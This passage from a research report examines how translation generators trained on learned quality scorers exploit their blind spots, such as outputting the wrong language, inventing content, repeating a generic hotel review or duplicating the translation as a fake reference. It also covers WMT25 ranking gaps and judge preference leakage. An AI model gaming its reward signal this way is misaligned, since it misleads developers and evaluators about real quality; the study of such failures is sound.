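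Each round builds on the previous one, so modest selection can add up quickly. Suppose the developer picks the translation the estimator scores highest out of eight, and training perfectly teaches the generator to produce translations like those picked. The generator's ordinary output then scores as well as the best of eight did before. Picking the best of eight again is equivalent to picking the best of 64 translations from the original generator, and a third round is equivalent to picking the best of 512.

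The earlier example of a blind spot involved a flaw that occurs in one output in 1,000 and always wins. With perfect imitation, the flaw would spread like this:

| Rounds of training | Outputs with the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 98% |

Real training only partly imitates the winning outputs, so the flaw takes more rounds to spread. But it can still stay too rare to notice for some time and then quickly spread to most outputs.

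### Whisky advice and the wrong language

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of late surge. In each round, they took 1,024 source sentences, generated eight translations of each and fine-tuned the generator on the highest-scoring one. They used two generators, Llama-2-7B and NLLB-200-1.3B, the latter a translation model that covers 200 languages. The rewards came from three quality estimators, including COMET-QE, an older model related to COMETKiwi.

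One Chinese source was a heading about how to drink a brand of whisky. COMET-QE gave these rewards to three English translations:

| Translation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct heading | 2.84 |
| Heading followed by five invented tips, such as never drinking alone | 5.60 |
| Heading in German instead of English | 4.58 |

If one of the eight candidates contained invented tips, it could easily outscore a correct translation, and the generator would then learn from it. He et al. found that translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language could stay rare through the early and middle rounds, then surge. In three of their four main settings, the reward kept rising while BLEURT fell, as in the curves Gao et al. measured with reward models.

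The worst result came from NLLB, which they trained to translate between English and Ukrainian and between Ukrainian and Czech. These are the averages over the four directions:

| NLLB | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the estimator | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| After training | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| After training with a penalty for gross errors | 79.3 | 65.9 |

Without the penalty, COMET rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18.0. He and colleagues read the outputs and found many in the wrong language. COMET was not the reward and used a human reference for every sentence, but a developer who checked only its average would still have reported an improvement. He and colleagues suggest that COMET and COMET-QE are similar enough to miss the same errors.

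COMET fell in two of the four translation directions. Its average still rose, mainly because the Czech–Ukrainian score jumped by 16.5 points. That jump is a warning sign, because BLEURT fell by 13.3 points for the same language pair.

The repair was simple. He and colleagues measured the length of each translation relative to its source and ran a program that identifies languages. They then changed the reward to

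r⁺(x, y) = −∞ if the relative length is outside a set range or the language is wrong

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) otherwise

A translation with a reward of minus infinity can never beat an acceptable one, so the generator stops learning from it. With this change, NLLB gained about 6.5 BLEURT points instead of losing 18.0.

Other runs went well without the penalty. With the same estimator and the same four language directions, Llama-2-7B gained 11.0 BLEURT points without the penalty and 10.9 with it. An estimator that works well for training one generator can therefore ruin another, so a developer can't rely on one successful run to predict how the next generator will turn out.

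The penalty also misses some errors. It doesn't catch an invented sentence of normal length in the right language, and language identification is unreliable for languages with very little text. He et al. say the problem isn't completely solved.

They asked professional translators to compare Llama-2-7B before and after training with the penalty. The translators judged the trained version at least as good in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. These figures include ties, so they don't measure how often the trained version was better. They did no human evaluation for Ukrainian or Czech, where the collapse and the repair were largest.

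### The hotel review that fits every reference

BLEURT detected the collapse of NLLB, but it can fail just as badly when it is the score being optimised. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training, in which the generator produces a set of candidates ŷ for each source and training minimises

Σ P(ŷ|x) · Δ(ŷ, y)

P is the generator's probability for the candidate, y is the human reference, and Δ is the loss under the chosen metric. Training therefore raises the probability of candidates that the metric scores highly. Yan and colleagues ran this training separately with several metrics.

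Optimising the English–German generator for BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% but reduced its BLEU score to zero. The generator tended to produce German text praising a hotel's location and helpful staff, whatever the source sentence was. Two nearly identical versions of this text made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test-set outputs.

BLEURT gave the hotel text 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you," although the text had nothing in common with either reference. Providing a reference therefore doesn't prevent inflated scores if the metric has learned to rate a certain kind of text highly regardless.

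Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the generator's training data, which made such sentences easy for it to produce. They suspect that similar data also influenced BLEURT. A blind spot in the estimator harms training only if the generator produces outputs in it often enough to be rewarded, so a generator trained on other data might never have reached this one.

The researchers saved the version of each generator that scored highest on the metric being optimised. For English–German, that version came after 550 training steps with COMET but 5,750 with BLEURT, because the BLEURT score kept rising as the translations deteriorated. A developer who trains until the score stops improving may therefore train longest on the scorer with the worst blind spot.

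Counting repeated outputs would also have revealed the collapse, without any scorer. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy, which was 11.55 for the human translations and 6.58 for the generator trained on BLEURT. An entropy of 6.58 bits is equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences shared among 3,003 different sources.

Adding a second metric to the reward, either COMET or BERTScore (which compares word vectors), prevented the collapse and restored the variety, as did mixing in ordinary training on human translations. Optimising COMET alone did not cause a collapse, although BLEU fell by 15%. But Yan and colleagues collected no human scores, and they acknowledge that their method can't reveal defects that all the metrics share.

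### Degenerate outputs in 2026

Newer estimators have similar blind spots. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained language models to translate between many languages, using the 2024 version of MetricX without references as the reward. On their scale, MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, with 0 the best. They give examples of bad outputs for an English sentence about safety in gymnastics that the generator was supposed to translate into Chinese:

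| Failure | Output | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | A translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| No translation | An English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 |
| Added content | Chinese, with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry | −2.05 |
| Self-made reference | A Chinese translation, a label and the same translation again | −2.91 |

A major error carries a 5-point penalty under MQM, so MetricX scored each of these outputs as if it contained less than one major error. Liu and colleagues also report that a quality estimator gives a perfect score to an exact copy of the source, and that training on such rewards led generators to copy their input in some language directions.

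MetricX and xCOMET accept an optional reference, which follows the translation in the same input. A generator can exploit this by writing its translation twice. The second copy appears where a reference would be, so it acts as a self-made reference that matches the translation perfectly. A generator with half a billion parameters learned to do this in 100% of its outputs, but larger ones did not.

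Liu and colleagues also trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model built on Llama 3, on MetricX alone. The share of its outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%, and the average output shrank to 40 tokens, against 62 for the human references. In other settings the outputs became too long, so a rule against only overlong translations would have missed part of the problem.

### Repairing the reward with two checks

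Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward to close these gaps, and called the method WALAR. The first check is a language identifier, GlotLID. Translations sometimes mix languages, so another program masks any words in the wrong language before GlotLID runs.

The second check looks for missing and invented content. A multilingual model turns every token in the source and the translation into a vector, and the method pairs up tokens with similar meanings. Suppose there are A such pairs, m source tokens and n tokens in the translation. Then

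P = A / n

R = A / m

w = 2PR / (P + R)

Invented content makes the translation longer without adding pairs, so it lowers P. Missing content leaves source tokens without partners, which lowers R. The alignment score w is high only if both are high. The full reward is

r = −25 if the language is wrong

r = MetricX score + 20 · w otherwise

They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The generator wrote eight translations of each source sentence. Training then made each translation more or less probable according to how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the average of the eight.

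Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the reward separately. The table gives results for translation out of a set of representative languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts word pieces, and outputs in the wrong language received xCOMET's minimum score:

| Reward used to train LLaMAX | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 |
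| MetricX, language check and alignment | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The third row is the most worrying because the failure is no longer obvious. With the language check, the generator got its highest xCOMET score, but its spBLEU was lower than before training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to added content, and the outputs averaged 79 tokens, compared with 62 for the references. A developer who stopped after fixing the language problem and audited with xCOMET would probably have released a worse generator than the original.

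The weight of 20 for the alignment score was chosen using spBLEU, because the neural metrics were expected to be inflated. As the weight rose from 0 to 20, spBLEU on the validation set increased from 12.88 to 19.71, while the MetricX and xCOMET scores got slightly worse. Choosing the weight by MetricX would have set it to 0, removing the alignment score.

On 1,414 language directions, the complete method improved every average for LLaMAX:

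| Evaluation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | 17.27 | 19.49 |
| xCOMET | 64.97 | 71.34 |
| MetricX, with reference | −7.42 | −5.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 57.25 | 67.03 |

The MetricX result is the least informative, because it comes from the same model that supplied the reward, with a reference added. The language check has the same weakness, because GlotLID's labels determined both which outputs received −25 in training and which received the minimum score from the neural metrics and the judge in evaluation. If GlotLID mistakes a closely related language for the target language, the output avoids the penalty in both training and evaluation.

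The spBLEU result is better evidence because spBLEU was not part of the reward, although Liu and colleagues used it to tune the method. For another generator, Qwen3-8B, spBLEU rose only from 13.75 to 14.25, and it fell slightly for translation into English.

Human annotators also compared LLaMAX before and after training, without knowing which translation was which version's:

| Language pair | Trained version better | Tie | Original better |
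|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

These are clear improvements in the less common languages the method is meant for, but they cover only two of the 1,414 language directions.

### When one reward outweighs another

A developer who adds checks or further scorers to the reward also has to balance them. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, point out that GRPO adds the rewards together before comparing them with the average, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the correlation of the first with the training signal is

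σ₁ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 for the first reward and 0.98 for the second. The generator then learns almost entirely from the second.

Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to produce readable translations into Chinese, with BLEURT and a readability score as rewards. Their own method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward separately before adding them, so that both have a similar influence. These are the shares of outputs that were not in Chinese:

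| Training method | Without language penalty | With language penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% |

The readability score was the main cause of this failure, so the experiment is weaker evidence against quality metrics than the collapse of NLLB or LLaMAX. But BLEURT's penalty was too small to prevent it. In an English–Japanese example, a simple English paraphrase got 0.99 for readability and 0.57 from BLEURT, while a Japanese translation of the same text got 0.40 and 0.69. When the rewards are simply added, the paraphrase has the higher total, 1.56 to 1.09.

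A language penalty largely fixed this. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge, the GRPO-trained generator beat the original in 33.2% of comparisons without the penalty and 71.5% with it. MO-GRPO reached 71.7% without the penalty and 74.0% with it. Balancing the rewards is useful when nobody has anticipated the failure, but it adds little once a direct check exists. Because the judge was a model, these results don't show whether people would have agreed.

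### TranslateGemma

Developers now use several of these methods together. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), by the Google Translate Research Team, describes open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, all based on Gemma 3.

Before reinforcement learning began, the TranslateGemma team had Gemini 2.5 Flash produce 128 translations of each source text and used MetricX without references to select the best ones as training data. Kovacs and colleagues tested a very similar reranking method with an older Gemini model, and human annotators found the selected translations worse than greedy ones. TranslateGemma's training data also included human translations for some languages, and the team used an additional filter to remove formatting problems and faulty translations.

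For reinforcement learning, the team combined five rewards:

| Reward | What it judges |
|---|---|
| MetricX-24, without reference | Overall translation quality |
| AutoMQM, without reference | Errors that a version of Gemma 3 marks in the translation |
| chrF | Overlap with a synthetic reference |
| Naturalness judge | Wording that a native speaker would not use |
| General reward model | Reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability |

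The ensemble is less varied than it looks. MetricX helped select the Gemini translations used as references for chrF, so chrF also rewarded the generator for output that resembled those selections. AutoMQM and MetricX were both trained on human MQM ratings. The naturalness judge was the generator's own base model with a prompt, so it may have failed to detect some of the generator's tendencies.

The team reported automatic results with MetricX-24, which it had also used to select data and as a reward, and with COMET. The report presents the rise in COMET scores as evidence that the gains extend to metrics the training did not explicitly optimise. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because COMET and MetricX were trained on much the same human ratings.

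Fortunately, professional translators also evaluated three of the models on ten language pairs. The last column gives the unweighted average of their MQM scores:

| Model | MetricX (lower is better) | COMET | Human MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 4.04 | 83.1 | 6.43 |
| TranslateGemma, 12 billion | 3.60 | 83.5 | 7.94 |
| TranslateGemma, 27 billion | 3.09 | 84.4 | 5.85 |

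Human evaluators rated the larger TranslateGemma model better overall than the Gemma 3 model it came from. Its scores improved in seven language pairs and were almost unchanged in the two with German as the target. For Japanese–English they got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4, because the model mistranslated more names. Errors in names were among those that COMET penalised too little in Amrhein and Sennrich's experiments.

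MetricX and COMET both rated the 12-billion-parameter model above the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the report concludes from these automatic results that the smaller model surpasses the larger one. But human annotators gave the smaller model worse scores in seven of the ten language pairs, better scores in two and the same score in one. For English–Serbian, it scored 15.8, compared with 10.4 for Gemma 3.

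The automatic results covered 55 language pairs and used different texts from the human evaluation, so differences between the test sets may partly explain the reversal. Metric interference would also produce this reversal, because the team had optimised only TranslateGemma for MetricX, and COMET is a related metric.

### What human judges have confirmed

Supporters of this training can argue that an imperfect estimator is still useful if it improves on the alternatives, which are poor for many languages. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on about 10,000 untranslated sentences with the penalty did markedly better by automatic metrics than continuing to train on up to 3 million additional sentence pairs from the web.

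Human evaluations support this argument for several generators. In these evaluations, a repaired or combined reward improved translation for Azerbaijani–Portuguese, English–Kannada and, with the larger TranslateGemma model, seven of ten language pairs. The translators who compared versions of Llama-2-7B rarely preferred the original. These results are better than those for selection with a single metric, which often failed to improve on greedy decoding.

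The evidence for the repairs themselves is less direct, because the human evaluations compared the trained generators with earlier versions or base models, not with generators trained on the unrepaired reward. People would almost certainly dislike getting Korean in place of Chinese, so a language check helps where that failure occurs. It is harder to tell how much they would notice the finer adjustments. TranslateGemma's human results also reflect its whole training process, including new data, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

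The repairs also target errors that a fairly simple program can find: the wrong language, the wrong length, and words without a counterpart. Translating "chard" as "Schmalz" would pass the first two checks and might pass the third, because both words refer to food. If the estimator overrates such fluent mistranslations, reinforcement learning can make them more common, just as selection did. An automatic check on names might have caught some of the errors in TranslateGemma's Japanese–English output, but only if the developer had known to include it.

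Training may therefore have lowered the estimator's recall, as in the earlier example of 10,000 translations, even where people preferred the results. To test this, an evaluator could score the human-annotated segments from Gemma 3 and TranslateGemma with MetricX, then compare the share of human-marked bad translations that MetricX flags for each model.

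## Automatic rankings checked against human judges at the WMT contests

The human evaluation of TranslateGemma covered three models from one company. WMT's yearly translation contest makes the same comparison for dozens of systems. The organisers first rank them with automatic metrics, then have people score the leading ones. Only some developers tune their systems on metrics, so interference should make the tuned systems rank lower with human judges than with the metrics.

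*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Teams submitted 36, and 11 teams said they used MBR decoding. The organisers added the other 24, mostly general language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which they simply prompted to translate.

### How AutoRank works

The organisers call their automatic ranking AutoRank. In 2025 it combined five scorers, a broader set than in 2024:

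- COMETKiwi-XL, without a reference
- XCOMET-XL and MetricX-24, with a reference
- GPT-4.1 and Command A (a language model from the company Cohere) as model judges, without a reference

Both judges used GEMBA-ESA, a prompt for scoring in the style of Error Span Annotation. Unlike COMETKiwi's input, the prompt names the target language. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody has shown that these scorers are reliable, the organisers used only chrF++.

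For each metric, AutoRank first rescales a system's average score, x:

z = (x − median) / (maximum − 25th percentile)

The median, maximum and percentile come from all the systems' averages on that metric. AutoRank then averages z over the metrics with equal weights and rescales the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems.

Using the 25th percentile instead of the minimum stops one very bad system from compressing the other systems' scores. But the scaling still uses the maximum, so if tuning lifts one system far above the rest on a metric, the gaps between the other systems shrink and that metric has less effect on how they rank.

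AutoRank also determines which systems people evaluate. The organisers take the eight highest-ranked "constrained" systems, which have open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, and then add the highest-ranked of the rest until they have about 18. The others keep their automatic rank as the official result, so people may never evaluate a system that the metrics underrate. In English–Egyptian Arabic, IRB-MT, which has a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 revise its own translations, was apparently selected only through the quota for constrained systems, while several systems with better automatic scores were left out. Human annotators ranked IRB-MT sixth of 18.

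### Tower-v2 and Shy-hunyuan-MT

In 2024, Tower-v2, which used COMET to choose its outputs, came first in every language pair in the automatic ranking, but not in the human one. The organisers were therefore cautious when they released the next automatic ranking in August 2025. Besides warning about re-ranking, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* notes that some developers had optimised their models for the metrics in AutoRank, and that model judges might not solve the problem because developers can optimise for those too.

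Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, came first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later evaluated. Its lead was often large. In English–Russian, its AutoRank was 1.0 and the next best was 4.2. The human ranking looked different, as these results for translation from English show:

| Target language | Shy's automatic place | Shy's human place | Shy's human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's human score |
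|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Ukrainian | 1 | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 4 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 1 | 4–5 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 1 | 7–11 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 10–15 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

A range means the human scores could not clearly separate neighbouring systems. The published human ranking also ranks a human translation alongside the systems, which pushes some of them down a place. The places in the table are counted without it because AutoRank doesn't include it.

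Gemini was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 language pairs. In 13 pairs, AutoRank put Shy above Gemini while human judges gave Gemini the higher score.

Kocmi and colleagues describe Shy's human results as considerably lower than those of the top systems, which is true of Icelandic and Japanese, but the fall was small in several other pairs. Shy still beat GPT-4.1 in Czech and Russian and was the best constrained system in 10 pairs, so it would have been a good choice for someone who needed a small, open translation model. The automatic ranking's main error was to place Shy above a stronger general model.

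### How Shy was trained and scored

Shy's developers had several large language models translate the same texts and fine-tuned Hunyuan-7B on the translations. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward that combined several scores. Kocmi and colleagues identify the scores as XCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA judge running on DeepSeek-V3, and think that training on them may explain the gap between the automatic and human rankings.

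One of Shy's rewards, XCOMET-XXL, is the larger version of AutoRank's XCOMET-XL, and the other uses GEMBA, the same prompt as AutoRank's two judges. Neither reward is identical to an AutoRank scorer, but all five scorers had some connection to Shy's training, because COMETKiwi and MetricX are also related to XCOMET.

The separate metric scores, which the preliminary ranking lists, show where Shy's lead came from. These are the results for six of the English–Czech systems (higher is better throughout):

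| System | COMETKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.628 | 0.565 | −6.5 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.630 | 0.576 | −6.6 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude 4 | 0.606 | 0.522 | −7.9 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
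| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy well above Gemini. The two GEMBA judges scored Gemini higher, even though Shy had been trained with another GEMBA judge, but Command A's margin was only 0.1 points. The human annotators also rated Gemini higher.

Laniqo is a more extreme case. Its developers trained a 9-billion-parameter model with contrastive preference optimisation and used quality estimation and MBR decoding to choose its outputs. Of the Czech systems that people evaluated, only Shy had a higher XCOMET score, but people and the two judges all placed Laniqo near the bottom.

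COMETKiwi scored eight Czech systems above Gemini, but human judges scored all eight below it. According to their developers, all eight had used metrics or quality estimation in training or to choose outputs. One of them, UvA-MT, was trained on GPT-4o-mini translations selected with a larger COMETKiwi model.

The LLM judges also made mistakes. For example, they overrated GPT-4.1, which was itself one of the judges. GPT-4.1 scored its own translations 6.7 points above Claude's, while human judges scored them only 1.2 points above. Favouritism probably explains little of this, because Command A also scored GPT-4.1's translations 5.6 points above Claude's.

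Tuned systems do not always rank lower with human judges than in the automatic ranking. Algharb, which used GRPO and MBR decoding, was 4th for English–Chinese in the automatic ranking and 1st in the human one. Kaze-MT's result is closer to what one would expect from interference. The system drew 512 candidates per text from untuned Qwen2.5 models and picked one by combining the rankings from COMETKiwi, MetricX-24 and a third estimator. For Japanese–Chinese, it was 4th in the automatic ranking but 7th to 12th in the human one.

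### Standard Arabic and Maasai

Shy's worst fall, in Egyptian Arabic, has a partly separate cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, and annotators were instructed to give 0 to a translation in the wrong language. The problem also affected ONLINE-B, a public translation service not known to have used metrics, which scored only 1.7.

The trained metrics gave these translations good scores. GPT-4.1 did better as a judge, and its top five systems were also the five that people preferred, though in a different order. But it still gave Shy 75 out of 100, while people gave Shy 3.2.

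The Maasai result is even weaker evidence of interference. Shy ranked first in the automatic ranking and fifth in the human one, but AutoRank used only chrF++ for Maasai, so no learned metric could have inflated Shy's place. Even the human translation scored just 9.6 out of 100, and the annotators' scores barely correlated with each other (0.17). A fair reading of the contest should leave out both languages, but most of the others still show a gap.

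### Noise, difficult texts and general models

Some of a top system's lead is luck, so it would tend to fall in a second ranking anyway. On texts that all the annotators scored, the correlation between their scores averaged 0.28 for English–Japanese and 0.23 for English–Chinese, so a system's exact place in those rankings is not very reliable. But luck should favour different systems in different languages. People scored Gemini above Shy in 14 of 16 language pairs. If the two were equally good, Gemini would do at least that well in only about one in 500 contests.

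A second look at the Serbian results supports this. A translation researcher found that the official annotators had overlooked words that don't exist in Serbian and marked correct passages as errors. The researcher rescored nine translations of 40 documents. Gemini stayed ahead of Shy, by 87.4 to 85.8, but Claude's score fell from 85.9 to 63.2, which shows how unreliable a single score can be.

The selection of difficult test texts was not the reason people preferred Gemini to Shy. The organisers used a model that predicts translation difficulty to pick hard news, social media and speech texts, but had too few literary texts to select them this way. Gemini still scored higher than Shy on the literary texts in 11 of 14 language pairs, lower in two and the same in one.

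Length is harder to rule out. Segments averaged roughly 100 words, whereas researchers have mostly tested these metrics on single sentences. The scorers often disagreed about such long segments. When the organisers sorted the systems' translations of each paragraph into ten groups by each scorer's ratings, two scorers put the same translation at least six groups apart in 24% of cases. Such disagreement is a good reason to distrust AutoRank in general, but it doesn't explain why the errors favoured the same system in one language after another.

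The two rankings also used somewhat different texts. AutoRank covered the whole test set, while people scored only the half on which the systems' translations differed most. Selecting those texts would tend to widen the differences between systems but seems less likely to reverse them.

The most serious alternative explanation is that metrics undervalue general language models, whether or not competing systems have been tuned. Claude 4 seems to fit this explanation, since it came 12th in the automatic ranking for both English–Chinese and English–Russian, but human judges placed it between second and fifth. However, it would also look undervalued if tuning had lifted other systems above it in the automatic ranking.

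Comparing Claude with ONLINE-B helps to separate the two explanations, because ONLINE-B is a translation service, not a general chat model. If metrics undervalued general models, AutoRank should place ONLINE-B too high relative to Claude. Human judges evaluated both systems in four languages other than Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri, and their ordering of the two matched AutoRank's in all four. ONLINE-B was ahead in Serbian, Estonian and Icelandic, and Claude was ahead in Japanese. These results are evidence against a general bias towards translation systems, although there are only four comparisons and nobody outside the service knows how ONLINE-B was trained.

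### Systems with an untuned version

The contest shows that the automatic and human rankings differ, but it doesn't prove that Shy's rewards caused its fall. Testing that would require a version of Shy without the metric tuning, and nobody entered the original Hunyuan-7B or the version from before reinforcement learning.

Command A comes closer to providing such a comparison. The organisers entered the ordinary model, and Cohere entered CommandA-WMT, a version tuned for translation that also used MBR decoding with MetricX to choose among 20 candidates. People evaluated both in seven language pairs besides Maasai. A lower AutoRank is better, and a higher human score is better:

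| Language pair | AutoRank, ordinary | AutoRank, tuned | Human score, ordinary | Human score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
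| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

The tuned version ranked higher on AutoRank in every pair. Human judges found it clearly better in the first three, found no clear difference in Italian and Korean, and found it clearly worse in the last two. A developer who relied on AutoRank would have released a better version for Czech but a much worse one for Egyptian Arabic.

The Arabic result also suggests that tuning can create the error that the metrics miss. People scored the ordinary Command A at 74.0, so it presumably wrote mostly Egyptian Arabic, while the tuned version presumably switched to standard Arabic much of the time. MetricX, which helped choose the tuned version's outputs, rated them higher than the ordinary model's (−7.0 against −8.5). Of the five scorers, only GPT-4.1 rated the ordinary version higher.

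Google Translate's entry, GemTrans, allows a similar comparison. Its developers started from Gemma 3 and used rewards based on translation metrics. In English–Czech, GemTrans had a better AutoRank than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (5.1 against 9.2, where lower is better) but a slightly lower human score (73.2 against 75.6). In English–Estonian, GemTrans did better on both measures, with a human score of 51.7 against 45.9.

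Even these comparisons don't isolate the metric's effect. Cohere also changed the training data and had the model reason step by step before translating, and GemTrans learned from new synthetic translations. A cleaner test would compare two versions of one system that differ only in whether the developer used the metric. WMT 2026, scheduled for 28–29 October in Budapest, again uses human evaluation, so a team could measure the difference by entering both versions.

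## One scorer for training and auditing AI systems beyond translation

Like developers of translation systems, developers of chat models and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) use scorers for both training and auditing. A reward model or a model judge supplies the training signal, and a model judge often grades the finished generator too.

| | In translation | In general AI training |
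|---|---|---|
| Generator | Translation system | Chat model or agent |
| Scorer | Quality estimator or other metric | Reward model or model judge |
| Audit | Ranking of systems | Quality leaderboard or safety evaluation |
| Human standard | Marked errors or scores from 0 to 100 | Preferences between answers, expert review |

### How a scorer ends up on both sides

A developer can unintentionally use the same scorer for training and audit, most simply by using the best available model for everything. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers commonly relied on GPT-4 and similar models both to write training data and to grade the results.

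If a company built its reward model and its safety judge from the same pretrained model, both would inherit that model's gaps in knowledge. Training both on the same preference data has a similar effect, because they learn the same raters' tastes.

Two otherwise unrelated judges can make the same mistake if they share a rubric, the written instructions on what a judge should reward. If the rubric rewards thoroughness, training with the first judge may teach the generator to look thorough, and the second judge may then reward that appearance too.

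The connection between training and auditing is hardest to trace when another model wrote the training data. A developer who downloads a public dataset may not know which model produced the answers, and most companies don't disclose what they trained on.

### Judges and their students

Li and colleagues measured this last kind of connection, which they call preference leakage. A judge overrates a generator because the generator learned from the judge's outputs or a related model's. The teacher is the model that writes the training answers, and the student is the generator that learns to imitate them.

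Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of a small model, the students, were then trained on each teacher's answers. The students started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, which avoided most of the influence that other teachers might already have had. The teachers then judged pairs of students on two standard tests, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

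If one student is simply better, both teachers should say so. Leakage shows up as disagreement, with each teacher preferring its own student. Let w₁ be the share of comparisons that a student wins when its own teacher judges, and w₂ the share when the other teacher judges. The leakage score is

(w₁ − w̄) / w̄, where w̄ = (w₁ + w₂) / 2

averaged over the two students. A score of 23.6% could mean, for example, that each student wins 61.8% of comparisons in front of its own teacher and 38.2% in front of the other. These are the averages over the two tests:

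| Teachers that also judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage exists in most model pairs. But every high score involves Gemini, so the results may reflect something unusual about how Gemini scores answers rather than a general rule. The scores near zero could also hide a shared bias. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both favour the same style, each will rate the other's student about as highly as its own, and the score will be near zero even if both judges overrate both students. A developer who trained on GPT-4o's answers and audited with Llama 3.3 would then have no independent check, even though the two models come from different companies.

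To save money, Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, a pair with high leakage. They varied the relationship between the judge and the teacher:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge and teacher are the same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| As above, but teacher then answered different prompts | 22.3% |
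| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to unintentional sharing. The judge's influence passed through an intermediate model to the new student with little loss, so a developer can be affected without using the judge's own outputs. The last row may understate the problem because GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weaker judge. A judge that often picks at random brings both students' win rates closer to 50%, which hides favouritism.

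Mixing in other data reduced leakage roughly in proportion, and there was no safe share of synthetic data below which it vanished.

### What the students inherit

The judges didn't seem to recognise their own students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify these answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, about the same as guessing. But when they trained BERT, a small language model, to identify which of three students had written an answer, it was right 82% of the time. The students' answers therefore had recognisable features, and the judges could respond to them without being able to name the source.

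Some of these features are superficial. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature while keeping the meaning. For GPT and Gemini, removing style cut leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing formatting cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. A good deal of leakage remained, so either the rewriting was incomplete or the judges also agreed with their students about content.

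These scores don't show which judge is right when two disagree. To find out, Li and colleagues used pairs of answers that people had already compared, where one answer came from a student model of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when people had preferred the other answer than when they had preferred the student model's, so GPT-4 favoured its student models more than people did.

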